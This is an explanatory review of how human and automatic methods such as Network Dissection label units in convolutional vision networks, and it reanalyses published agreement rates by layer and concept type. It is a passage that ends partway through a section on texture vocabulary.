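# Human and automatic labels for units in vision networks: where they agree, where they differ, and what that shows

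## What is a unit in a vision network, and how does it get a label?

A convolutional neural network takes in an image and outputs an answer about it, such as "kitchen" or "dog". It does this through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from those of the layer before it. The last set is the answer. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should stand for. They are a by-product of training, which adjusts the network's weights until most of its answers are right. Still, some of them track things people have words for. For example, one number goes up when the image contains a lamp, and another when it contains stairs. Since about 2014, researchers have been naming these numbers, first by asking people and later by computation. People accept the names more readily in some layers than in others, and it is not obvious what that difference means.

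### Layers, units and receptive fields

Most layers in such a network are convolutional, which means that they apply each filter, a small grid of weights, at every position in their input. The network lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. The resulting grid of values, one for each position, is the filter's activation map. A large value (a strong activation) means that the patch at that position resembles the pattern in the filter.

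A convolutional layer has many filters. Each filter produces one map, or channel, and each channel is a unit. Many networks also end in a few fully connected layers, where each neuron is a unit. The neuron combines all the outputs of the previous layer into a single number for the whole image.

Much of the early work in this area is based on AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) gives its dimensions. The first layer has 96 units, each with a map of 55 by 55 values. The second has 256 units with maps of 27 by 27. The third and fourth have 384 units each and the fifth has 256, all with maps of 13 by 13. For a single photograph, conv5 therefore produces 256 maps of 169 values each. A "higher" layer is one further from the input image, so conv5 is the highest of the five.

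Maps in higher layers are smaller, but each value in them can be affected by a larger area of the photograph, called its receptive field. Calculated from AlexNet's design, the field is 19 pixels wide just after the first convolutional layer and 195 pixels wide just after the fifth. Zhou and colleagues suspected that units depend on a smaller area in practice. To measure it, they took the images that activated each unit most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different position in each copy with a random patch 11 pixels square. Where the patch changed the activation a lot, the pixels beneath it mattered to the unit. In the network they had trained on scenes, the fields measured this way were about 18 pixels wide at the bottom and 72 at the top.

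This limits what a unit can detect. Eighteen pixels of a photograph may contain an edge, a patch of blue or part of a grating, but seldom a recognisable lamp. A unit in conv5 takes input from about a third of the image's width, enough to include a lamp and some of the table under it.

Higher layers also depend more on what the network was trained to do. Zhou and colleagues compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained to classify objects and the other to classify scenes. They showed both networks about 200,000 pictures, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, and found the 100 that produced the strongest average activation at each layer. Just after the second convolutional layer, 55 of the 100 were object pictures in the object-trained network, compared with 47 in the scene-trained network. In the second fully connected layer, the counts were 78 and 24.

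### Why researchers want names

Without labels, an account of how a network reaches its answer is a list of index numbers. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) show how labels can help. They studied VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced units in its last convolutional layer to output zero, one at a time, to find the four whose loss most harmed its recognition of ski resorts. Silencing those four together cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The four units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. With these labels, a reader learns something about how the network recognises a ski resort, as well as that it relies on few units for this class.

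Labelling units also has a practical use. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a tool for safety audits, and says that the opacity of vision networks hinders their use in healthcare and the justice system. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who developed the best-known automatic method, *Network Dissection*, were more cautious about what labels can achieve. Their project page lists unit 13 of AlexNet's conv5 as a lamp detector and unit 53 as a stairway detector, and describes such observations as "just a hint" that networks may not be wholly opaque.

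### Asking people

The direct way to name a unit is to show someone its top images, the ones that activate it most strongly, and ask what they have in common. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2014 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw 60 top images for one unit, each cut down to the region that activated it. The worker wrote a word or phrase for the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The researchers supplied no list of permitted words because they did not want a dictionary to steer the answers. To catch careless work, they added three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and a worker could not submit the task without marking those as misfits.

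The second step scores each label by the share of images that fit it, which is the unit's precision. If the worker writes "lamp" and rejects 12 of the 60 images, the precision is 80%. In each layer, about 60% of units had a precision above 75%.

People may write different phrases for the same unit. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe how they chose one phrase per unit for a test in which other people voted on human and automatic labels without knowing which was which. Three people each wrote a short phrase for a unit and stated how confident they were. If they agreed, the most common phrase became the unit's human label. Otherwise, the phrase with the highest stated confidence was used, so a "human label" can be the view of only one of the three people.

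Human labelling is slow. A layer of AlexNet has a few hundred units, but some layers in later networks have thousands, and Zhou and colleagues gave up on it at that scale. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that even with better pictures of what activates a unit, someone usually still has to inspect them and decide whether they make sense.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the person who looks at a unit's top images with a calculation. It treats each unit as if it were a segmentation program, which marks the pixels of an image that belong to some thing. If the pixels where a unit is active overlap enough with the pixels that people have labelled "dog", the unit gets the label "dog". The method needs no further training of the network; it only runs images through the network and records the activations.

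It does need a large stock of labelled images, and for this Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset. Broden merges five existing collections that cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, surface materials and textures, and adds colour names. It contains 63,305 images by the count in *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field. Its labels fall into six categories:

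| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | a region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | a region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | a region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels |

The rows add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues give the total as 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released includes a step that picks a single primary category for each word, which suggests that such overlaps exist. A pixel can also have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

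With Broden in hand, the program works through every unit of a layer in the same way.

It runs all the images through the network and collects the unit's activation maps. It then sets a threshold $T_k$ for unit $k$ so that only 0.5% of the unit's activations, over all positions in all images, lie above it. A conv5 unit in AlexNet produces about 10.7 million activations on Broden (63,305 images times 169 positions), and about 53,000 of them are above the threshold. That is fewer than one position per image on average, so most images contain no active region for a given unit, or a very small one. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit with generally large activations has no advantage over one with small activations. For the same reason, a unit that detects nothing in particular has about as much active area as a perfect dog detector.

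The program then stretches the unit's map to the size of the labels, because the map may be 13 by 13 while the labels are drawn on an image more than 200 pixels wide. It places each value at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest values. Every pixel where the stretched map reaches $T_k$ belongs to the unit's active region. Regions made this way have soft, blobby outlines that are unlikely to follow the edge of a dog's ear.

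The program then compares the active region with each concept in turn. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. Writing $M_k(x)$ for the active region of unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels in that image that carry the label $c$, the score is

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

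where the bars count pixels. The sums run over the dataset before the division, so the result is one score for the unit and the concept together and not an average of scores per image. An image in which the concept fills half the frame therefore weighs more than one in which it is a speck in the corner.

The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same category as $c$. The pictures in the texture collection, for instance, have no object labels. If one of them showed a dog, a good dog detector would be active on it, and without this restriction the program would count that activity as an error.

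An IoU of 1 would mean that the unit is active on exactly the labelled pixels, and no unit comes close. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. Many units pass this threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues give each unit only the label with the highest IoU. One unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, is active on both horses and dogs, so a single label leaves one of them out. To rate a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts its units detect, which they call the number of unique detectors.

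### What a score of 0.04 amounts to

Suppose the images relevant to some concept contain 100,000 pixels. The concept covers 1,000 of them, and the unit's active region covers 500, which is the 0.5% that the threshold allows. The two regions share 60 pixels, so together they cover 1,000 + 500 − 60 = 1,440 pixels, and the IoU is 60/1,440, or about 0.042. This is high enough for the unit to pass, and it gets this concept as its label if no other concept scores higher. Yet only 12% of the unit's active pixels lie on the concept, and the unit is inactive on 94% of the concept's area.

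This unit may be a poor detector, but it overlaps with the concept twelve times as much as chance would produce, since an active region scattered at random would share only about 5 pixels with the concept. The cut-off separates units related to a concept from unrelated ones, but passing it does not show that a unit responds mostly to that concept.

Well-matched units score considerably higher than this. The project page shows thirty units, chosen as good examples, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. With the areas in the example above, a score of 0.293 would require 340 shared pixels, or 68% of the active region.

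A unit with a low IoU can also be a useful detector, since blurred outlines lower the score as well as wrong locations. In the 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found a unit that scored 0.09 for "airplane", although no image in the network's training data carried that label. They then used only the unit's peak activation to decide which photographs from ImageNet, a separate collection with labelled objects, showed an aeroplane. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. So the unit was fairly good at detecting whether a picture contained an aeroplane, but much worse at marking its exact pixels.

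The cut-off is also harder to reach for some concepts. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the total area, while a unit is active on only about 0.5%. A unit whose active region lay entirely on such a colour would score roughly 0.5/9, or 0.055. If a colour filled more than an eighth of all pixels, even a unit active only on that colour would score below 0.04. Small, distinctive objects don't have this limit. This affects any comparison between layers, because colours make up a large part of what the lowest layers detect.

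Bau and colleagues report that the exact cut-off makes little difference to their comparisons between networks. A stricter cut-off reduces the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks much the same. For an individual unit that scores 0.042, however, whether it gets a label depends on the cut-off chosen.

### Human judgement in automatic matching

"Automatic" here means that no person looks at the unit, but the labels still depend on earlier human work. People outlined and named most of the regions in Broden's photographs. A program assigns the colour labels, but its rule for which shades count as "orange" comes from how colour words accompany pictures on Google Images, so it indirectly reflects human usage.

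Researchers then decided which of those words to keep. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", removed 29 words as too general ("machine" for a car, for example) and left out any concept with fewer than ten sample images. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) made different choices when it reworked Broden as training data for a segmentation network. It merged similar concepts, removed objects that appeared in fewer than 50 images or covered fewer than 50,000 pixels, and mapped more than 400 scene labels onto 365. Dissecting the same unit with this list instead of the original could give it a different label.

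A unit can only receive a name that is on the list. Bau and colleagues note that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that people would recognise but that Broden lacks. Their 2020 version of the method widened the list to 1,825 concepts, raised the share of activations that count as active from 0.5% to 1%, and marked the regions with a trained segmentation model instead of relying on human outlines. The vocabulary was still fixed, which more recent methods such as LINE try to avoid by having a language model propose the words.

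The concept labels in Broden can also be wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) got inconsistent results from a set of Broden concepts, checked the images by hand, and dropped 27 concepts with unreliable labels, keeping the other 143. It used a repackaged version of the dataset made of cropped images, so some of the errors may have come from the cropping rather than the original annotators. Still, nearly one concept in six is a lot, and Broden remains widely used. *CE-FAM* (2025) describes it as a common choice in research that explains networks through concepts. If the images labeled "striped" are not striped, a unit that responds to stripes will score badly for "striped", and the IoU will not show whether the unit or the labels are at fault.

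## How often did people accept the automatic labels?

IoU measures how much a unit's activation overlaps Broden's regions, so a good score does not prove that a person would find the label apt. To check this, Bau and colleagues showed annotators a unit's top images next to a label and counted how many labels the annotators accepted. For comparison, they used human-written labels from the annotation work that Zhou and colleagues began in 2014.

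### The 2014 annotations

There were no automatic labels to test in 2014. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know what people saw in the units of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. They collected labels for the third and fourth convolutional layers directly, and for the first, second and fifth after pooling, a step that shrinks each activation map but leaves the number of units the same. The six groups in which workers could place a unit's theme were:

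- simple elements and colours, such as "horizontal lines" or "blue"
- materials and textures, such as "wood"
- regions and surfaces, such as "road"
- object parts, such as "leg"
- objects, such as "car"
- scenes, such as "kitchen"

The precision of the labels varied a good deal, even within one layer. In six examples that Zhou and colleagues printed from the fifth layer of the scene-trained network, precision was 96% for "legs", 93% for "ocean", 84% for "lamps", 70% for "pool table", 60% for "dinner table" and 54% for "shrubs". The worker who came up with "shrubs" then rejected about 28 of the 60 images.

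Zhou and colleagues counted the kinds of concept in each layer using only units with a precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the total. The last three examples fall below that threshold. They also plotted each layer's average precision on an axis from 50% to 80%, so a typical label fitted between half and four fifths of the images.

These figures had little independent checking. The same person wrote the label and judged the images, and could raise the precision by choosing a broader word, such as "plants" instead of "shrubs". The three planted misfits only tested whether workers were paying attention. They probably looked nothing like the unit's top images, so a worker could spot them without having found a good label.

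### The 2017 vote

In the test of Network Dissection, other people judged the labels. The test used AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2018), clearly describes the procedure.

The researchers started from the human labels, the single phrase per unit that they had picked, by agreement or confidence, from three people's descriptions. (The 2014 paper mentions neither the three writers nor the confidence scores, although the later accounts attribute them to it.)

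Annotators then saw each chosen description with a visualisation of the unit and said whether the description was valid. If they agreed that it was, the unit counted as an "interpretable unit"; otherwise it was excluded. Every percentage that Bau and colleagues report for the vote is therefore a percentage of interpretable units only.

In the vote, an annotator saw a word or short phrase above fifteen images, with highlights on the regions that most strongly activated the unit. The annotator answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Some phrases were human labels and others came from Network Dissection. The researchers mixed them at random and did not reveal which was which, so annotators could not favour a label because a person had written it.

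"Most" is a fairly lenient standard. Eight of the fifteen patches are enough, so a label like "shrubs", with a precision of 54%, could get a yes here despite missing the 75% threshold used in 2014. The vote also covers only the top images, not the unit's weaker activations. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out this limit in this test and several later ones.

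Bau and colleagues report these results:

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human consistency | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Human consistency is the share of the human labels that a second group of annotators accepted. In every layer, it is higher than the acceptance rate for automatic labels, by 45 percentage points at conv1 and 20 at conv5. Human consistency stays between 76% and 83% from conv1 to conv4, then rises to 91% at conv5. Acceptance of the automatic labels jumps after conv1, hardly changes from conv2 to conv4, and jumps again at conv5.

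Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If each label is treated as an independent yes or no, the 95% margin of error on human consistency is about ±4 percentage points at conv5 and ±10 at conv1, which had only 57 labels. Conv5's lead over conv1 is therefore uncertain, but its lead over the three layers between them is less likely to be due to chance because those layers had more labels.

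It is not quite clear what the researchers counted. Bau and colleagues describe the figures as the portion of labels that annotators rated as descriptive, while Zhou and colleagues, in their longer 2017 paper, call them "average positive votes". These would differ if several people voted on each label, and none of the accounts includes the number of voters. The figures for small groups of units suggest the first reading. For instance, conv4 had nine units for materials, and their rates are 78% and 89%, which are 7 and 8 out of 9. Averaging several votes per label would probably have produced some rates that don't correspond to a whole number of units.

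The accounts also mention no deliberately wrong labels, which would have shown how readily annotators accept any label. But the annotators rejected 63% of the automatic labels at conv1, so they were not simply approving every label they saw.

### A second vote on labels that had passed a first

"Human consistency" is the share of human labels accepted by one group that a second group also accepted, which was 91% at conv5. Before the vote, each label had been selected from three descriptions and validated by other annotators, so the figure does not measure how often people give a unit the same name. If people always repeated each other's verdicts, it would be 100% in every layer, however many units had been dropped along the way. The published accounts do not report how often the three original writers agreed.

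A figure like this depends on how careful the annotators are and on how many bad labels pass the first vote. A test by Oikarinen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how careless annotators are. They chose five units with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard" and asked nine Mechanical Turk workers whether the concept fitted each image in a set. The researchers already knew the correct answers, and the workers were wrong about 13% of the time.

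Suppose each label gets one vote per round, and annotators in every layer reject fitting labels at the same rate as they accept bad ones. In a layer of 100 units where 50 of the human labels fit, annotators accept about 50 labels in the first round, including six or seven bad ones. In the second round they accept about 39 of those 50, which gives a human consistency of 77%. In a layer where 80 of the 100 labels fit, they accept about 72 in the first round and about 61 of those in the second, or 84%. The annotators are equally careful in both layers, but consistency is lower in the first layer because more of the accepted labels are bad, and most bad labels are rejected when someone else checks them.

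The real figures partly follow this pattern. At conv2, only 49% of the units passed the first vote and human consistency was 76%, both the lowest of any layer. Both figures were highest at conv5, where consistency reached 91%. That error rate cannot explain a consistency so high, since even a layer of perfect labels would score only 87%. Either annotators made fewer mistakes about conv5 units, or several people voted on each label and some of their errors cancelled out. The comparison is loose in any case, because deciding whether one picture shows a lizard is a different task from deciding whether a phrase suits fifteen patches.

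### Counting the units that dropped out

The validation step removed 39 of the 96 units (41%) at conv1, 51% at conv2 and 24% at conv5. Nobody voted on the automatic labels of the removed units, so the acceptance rates of 37% at conv1 and 71% at conv5 cover only 59% and 76% of the units in those layers.

The layers can be compared by dividing the number of accepted automatic labels by the total number of units in each layer. At conv1, people accepted the automatic label for 37% of 57 units, or about 21, which is 22% of the layer's 96 units. At conv5, they accepted it for 71% of 194 units, or about 138, which is 54% of the layer's 256. The table gives this share for every layer, next to the share of all units whose human label passed the first vote.

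| Layer | Human label passed the first vote | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 59% | 22% |
| conv2 | 49% | 28% |
| conv3 | 64% | 35% |
| conv4 | 67% | 40% |
| conv5 | 76% | 54% |

On this count, acceptance of the automatic labels does rise from each layer to the next, and the rate at conv5 is about two and a half times the rate at conv1, compared with a little under twice in the original figures. Leaving out units therefore raised all the rates, but raised those of the lower layers most.

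The last column counts every excluded unit as a failure of the automatic method, which is too harsh. Units were excluded because their human labels failed, but those labels may have been poorly chosen. When the three writers disagreed, the researchers used the most confident writer's phrase, which may have been wrong. Another phrase might have suited the unit, and so might the concept that Network Dissection had picked from Broden. If annotators would have accepted the automatic label of every excluded unit, the rates would be about 63% at conv1 and 78% at conv5. The true rates must lie between these and the ones in the table. Only a vote on the excluded units could show where, but the upper figures are hard to believe because the automatic labels did poorly even on units with a clear theme.

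The exclusions also favor the human labels over the automatic ones, because the human labels in the vote had already passed an earlier vote on the same units and the automatic labels had not. It is fairer to compare the automatic labels with the human labels' results in that first vote. At conv5, this gives 76% for the human labels and somewhere between 54% and 78% for the automatic labels. The human labels were probably still better, but the gap may be smaller than the 20 points in the original results.

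### Later tests with other denominators

A later paper, *GAN Dissection* (2018), did measure how often people gave the same unit the same name. It studied a generative adversarial network (GAN) that generates pictures of living rooms, whereas AlexNet classifies images. The paper collected five to nine human labels for each of 512 units in one layer, 3,728 labels in all. For 201 of the units (39%), at least half of the labels used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

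The researchers then labelled those 201 units automatically, using a segmentation model to mark objects in the images. The method found a confident label, with an IoU above 0.05, for 154 units. For 104 of these, the label matched the word people had used. Most of the other labels were slightly more or less specific than the human ones, such as "ottoman" for what people called a sofa. In a second round, most annotators accepted the human label for all 201 units and the automatic label for 149 of the 154, or 96%.

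So people accepted all the human labels in a layer where they had independently agreed on a word for only 39% of the units. The 96% for automatic labels also leaves out the units people could not agree on, as well as those for which the method had no confident answer. The 149 accepted automatic labels cover 74% of the 201 units with an agreed name and 29% of all 512. The 25-point gap between this 96% and the 71% from AlexNet's conv5 therefore does not show that automatic labelling improved by that much.

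*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids this kind of filtering. Its newer automatic method chose labels in this test from the 20,000 most common English words, a far larger vocabulary than Broden's. The researchers drew 200 units at random from each of five layers in two networks, or all the units if a layer had fewer. Three annotators, each with at least 10,000 previously approved tasks, rated each label against the unit's ten top images. On average they agreed with the labels, and they found units in very early and very late layers the easiest to explain.

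The good result for late layers fits the 2017 vote, but the good result for early layers differs from it, because the automatic labels did worst at conv1 in that vote. The wider vocabulary, the absence of a validation step, and the use of ResNets, a later and much deeper design than AlexNet, may all be part of the reason. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the two studies which changes mattered. They do show that people can accept automatic labels for units near the input.

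### How the researchers explained the pattern

Bau and colleagues took the 91% at conv5 as a sign that people recognise objects and parts more readily than the shapes and textures typical of lower layers, and agree about them more.

They attributed the low acceptance of automatic labels at conv1 to the vocabulary, because the colours and textures in Broden are enough to match good interpretations for only a minority of units there. At the highest layer, they considered the automatic labels comparable to descriptions written by people. That is generous, since annotators accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones, rejecting the automatic labels about three times as often.

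Zhou and colleagues argue in their longer paper that people have "no trouble identifying" units that detect high-level concepts, but that lower-level detectors, particularly those for textures, are harder to label. Zhou repeats this in his thesis, without singling out textures. Both claims are about kinds of concept, whereas the totals above are for layers, each of which contains a mixture. Even conv5 has 12 units for colours and 23 for textures among its 194, and the longer paper gives separate acceptance rates for them.

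## Do people agree more about objects than about colours and textures?

At conv5, the second group of annotators accepted the human label for all 12 colour units and 22 of the 23 texture units. They accepted it for 103 of 114 object units and 17 of 21 scene units, so they agreed less often on these high-level concepts than on colours and textures. The figures come from the longer 2017 paper, in which Zhou and colleagues sorted the interpretable units of each layer into six types. This table gives human consistency by type, with the number of units in brackets. Every published rate fits a whole number of units, so we can add up the accepted labels across layers, as in the last column.

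| Type of unit | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92% (36) | 80% (45) | 82% (44) | 84% (19) | 100% (12) | 85% (156) |
| Texture | 68% (19) | 81% (53) | 83% (64) | 81% (72) | 96% (23) | 82% (231) |
| Material | – | 50% (2) | 100% (2) | 78% (9) | 100% (8) | 86% (21) |
| Part | – | – | 92% (13) | 94% (17) | 88% (16) | 91% (46) |
| Object | 50% (2) | 68% (22) | 84% (109) | 83% (127) | 90% (114) | 84% (374) |
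| Scene | – | 25% (4) | 67% (15) | 71% (14) | 81% (21) | 70% (54) |

Across all layers, agreement on colours, textures and objects is within three percentage points. Agreement is lowest for scenes, arguably the highest-level type. Textures clearly lag only in conv1, where agreement on them is 68%.

The automatic labels for the same units differ more by type:

| Type of unit | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | All layers |
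|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 44% | 53% | 55% | 42% | 67% | 51% |
| Texture | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% | 48% |
| Material | – | 50% | 50% | 89% | 75% | 76% |
| Part | – | – | 85% | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Object | 0% | 59% | 57% | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| Scene | – | 50% | 53% | 29% | 86% | 59% |

Many of these cells contain few units. If each label is treated as an independent yes or no, the 95% range for colour units at conv5 is 74% to 100%, even though people accepted every label. The range starts at 63% for the eight material units and runs from 58% to 95% for scene units. It is narrower for object units, at 83% to 95%. For textures at conv1, people accepted 13 of 19 labels (68%), and the range is 43% to 87%.

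Combining types gives a somewhat firmer comparison. At conv5, people accepted 42 of the 43 human labels on colour, texture and material units (98%), and 134 of the 151 on part, object and scene units (89%). If the type of unit made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur about 6% of the time. That is too weak to conclude that people agree more about colours and textures, and it gives no evidence that they agree more about objects.

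### Does the mix of types explain the rise?

Bau and colleagues' explanation could still be right about the layers as a whole. Higher layers have more units for objects and fewer for colours, so if people agreed more easily about objects, consistency would rise with the share of objects. One can check this by applying one layer's agreement rates for each category to another layer's mix of categories.

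Conv3 and conv5 are the best pair for this, because both have units of all six types. Between them, human consistency rises from 83% to 91%. Applying conv5's rates to conv3's mix gives

$$\frac{44(1.00) + 64(0.96) + 2(1.00) + 13(0.88) + 109(0.90) + 15(0.81)}{247} \approx 0.93$$

The change in the mix of units explains none of the rise from 83% at conv3 to 91% at conv5. If the mix were responsible, applying conv5's rates to conv3's mix would give a figure closer to 83%. The result is slightly above 91%, because conv3 has more of the colour and texture units that did so well at conv5. Applying conv3's rates to conv5's mix gives 83%, the same as conv3's actual figure.

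The small cells weaken this conclusion only slightly. For the mix to explain the whole rise, the true acceptance rate for colour and texture units at conv5 would have to be about 75%. At that rate, the chance of people accepting at least 34 of the 35 labels is about one in 2,000.

For the automatic labels, the mix of unit types explains part of the rise in acceptance from 54% at conv3 to 71% at conv5. Applying conv5's acceptance rates to conv3's mix gives 65%, which attributes about 6 of the 17 points to the change in mix. Applying conv3's rates to conv5's mix gives 57%, which attributes about 3 points to it. Texture units, on which automatic labels did poorly, fell from 26% of the interpretable units at conv3 to 12% at conv5. Most of the rise occurred within types, especially objects (57% to 75%) and scenes (53% to 86%).

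So some difference between layers, other than the type of unit, raised human consistency. One possible cause is the size of the patches that annotators saw. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues measured receptive fields about 52 pixels wide at conv3 and 72 at the top of the convolutional layers. A larger patch shows more of what surrounds a colour or texture, which may help people decide whether a phrase fits. Another possible cause is the first vote, which probably let through a smaller share of bad labels at conv5. The breakdown by type cannot separate these effects.

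### What makes a unit a "texture unit"?

All of this depends on whether the researchers based each unit's type on the phrase a person wrote for it or on the concept Network Dissection matched to it. Zhou and colleagues mention the "type of description" without specifying whose description they mean.

Several details suggest that the table groups units by their matched concept. Its six types are exactly Broden's six categories. The workers who described the units in 2014 used different groups, with materials and textures together and regions and surfaces in a separate group, so someone would have had to sort their phrases again to produce the table. The code that Bau and colleagues released already records each unit's best-matching concept in every Broden category and counts detectors by category. Its file list includes no annotators' answers.

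Another hint comes from the lower layers, where four conv2 units are listed as scene units even though their measured receptive fields were only about 37 pixels wide. A person would seldom label patches that small "kitchen", but an automatic method easily could, since it only measures overlap. Annotators accepted the human label for only one of the four units.

If the types nevertheless come from the human phrases, conv5 contradicts the simple claim about high-level concepts, since people rejected only one of 35 colour and texture phrases. If they come from the matched concepts, which is more likely, the human consistency figures cannot test the claim. For example, one of the paper's figures shows a conv4 unit that people described as "windows" but Network Dissection matched to the texture "chequered". That unit would count as a texture unit, yet the second vote on its human label would be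 about windows. The 96% for texture units at conv5 could therefore include many phrases that name objects.

The acceptance rates for automatic labels are easier to interpret because, under this reading, the type describes the label that people judged. People accepted 39% of the texture labels at conv5 and 75% of the object labels, which supports the narrower claim that Network Dissection's texture labels often fail. But they accepted the human labels for 22 of the 23 units with these texture labels, so the low rate doesn't show that people struggle with textures. The annotators evidently saw a common theme in the pictures, but it usually wasn't the texture that the program had picked.

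There is also no breakdown by type of the 62 conv5 units that failed the first vote. If 20 of them were texture units, the layer would have 43 texture units, and only 22 of those (51%) would have a human label that passed both votes. The loss among object units could be equally large.

### What people call objects

Studies of naming give a more direct comparison, because the type of thing people are naming is known in advance. In the classic study of objects, *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that people divide the world most naturally at one level of abstraction, the basic level. "Chair" is at this level, between the broader "furniture" and the narrower "kitchen chair". Basic-level categories are the broadest ones whose members share many attributes, have similar shapes and are used with similar movements. Two chairs, for example, look much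 more alike than a chair and a lamp, which are both furniture.

In one experiment, students wrote down names for colour pictures of objects. Some students saw only one picture from each broad category, so "furniture" would have been enough to pick out a chair. Others saw all 54 pictures, including two of each kind of object, so only a name like "kitchen chair" would have distinguished one chair from the other. The set of pictures made almost no difference, and students used the basic-level name, such as "chair", in 1,595 of 1,618 answers (about 99%). The researchers also verified that students from the same population knew the broader and narrower names.

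This supports part of the explanation for the 2017 result. If a unit responds to chairs, the three people describing it have an obvious word to write. But Rosch and colleagues chose their objects to suit the question. Each object needed a single broader category that five judges named unanimously, and at least two common subtypes that all five listed. Their pictures also showed recognisable objects, while a unit's top images may contain half a chair and some carpet. They did not test colours or textures, so there is no equivalent figure to compare with the 99%.

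Agreement is much lower when people label everything in a photograph. ADE20K, which supplies Broden's scenes and many of its objects and parts, relied on a single expert annotator partly because different people use different names. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) had this annotator label 61 of the images again after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label both times. Another 6.0% got a different name, such as "car" in one round and "truck" in the other, or "palm tree" and then "tree". The remaining pixels differed because the annotator drew outlines differently (5.7%) or labelled an object in only one of the rounds (5.9%). A few images accounted for most of the naming differences, since the median image had them in only 0.3% of its pixels.

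Two outside annotators with experience of image labelling then labelled 20 images. Even the better of the two disagreed with the expert on 58.5% of the pixels. Objects the annotator had not marked accounted for 35.8% of pixels, and different names for 14.9%. Among the pixels unaffected by missing objects, the annotator and the expert gave different names to about 23%. The images were mostly ordinary indoor and outdoor scenes, full of things with common names.

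*ATLANTIS* (2021), which presents a collection of labelled photographs of rivers, lakes and other bodies of water, also found that people match their own earlier work better than other people's. Three of its annotators relabelled 52 images, including some chosen because they were easy to get wrong. They matched the approved labels on 90% to 95% of pixels in images they had labelled before, but on only 79% to 84% across the whole set.

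Part of the difficulty is deciding what to label and what to call it. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), which outlines objects in videos of kitchens, removed most of that difficulty by giving annotators a list of the objects to look for. Five annotators worked separately on the same 186 images, which had 1,422 listed objects in total. All five outlined 940 of the objects, and all five left out another 295 as not visible. They split on the remaining 187, or 13%. For the objects that everyone outlined, the average IoU between two people's regions was 90.3%. People can therefore agree closely on where a named object is, at least when they agree that it is visible.

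The 2017 vote was closer to this task than to free naming, because the annotators did not have to come up with a phrase. "Chair" comes to mind faster than "honeycombed", but that should have affected the annotators much less than the people who wrote the phrases.

### What people call textures, materials and colours

Texture words have no obvious equivalent of the basic level, and several can be right at once. Broden takes its textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) explain that a piece of marble can be veined, stratified and cracked at the same time. They call such attributes subjective and materials objective. If one person labels a unit "veined" and another labels it "cracked", both may be right.

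The dataset's vocabulary hides some of this variety. Cimpoi and colleagues reduced a list of 98 texture words, collected by Bhushan, Rao and Lohse, to 47. They dropped words that described surface shape, such as "corrugated", or did not clearly correspond to something visible, such as "messy". They also merged near-synonyms, such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed".

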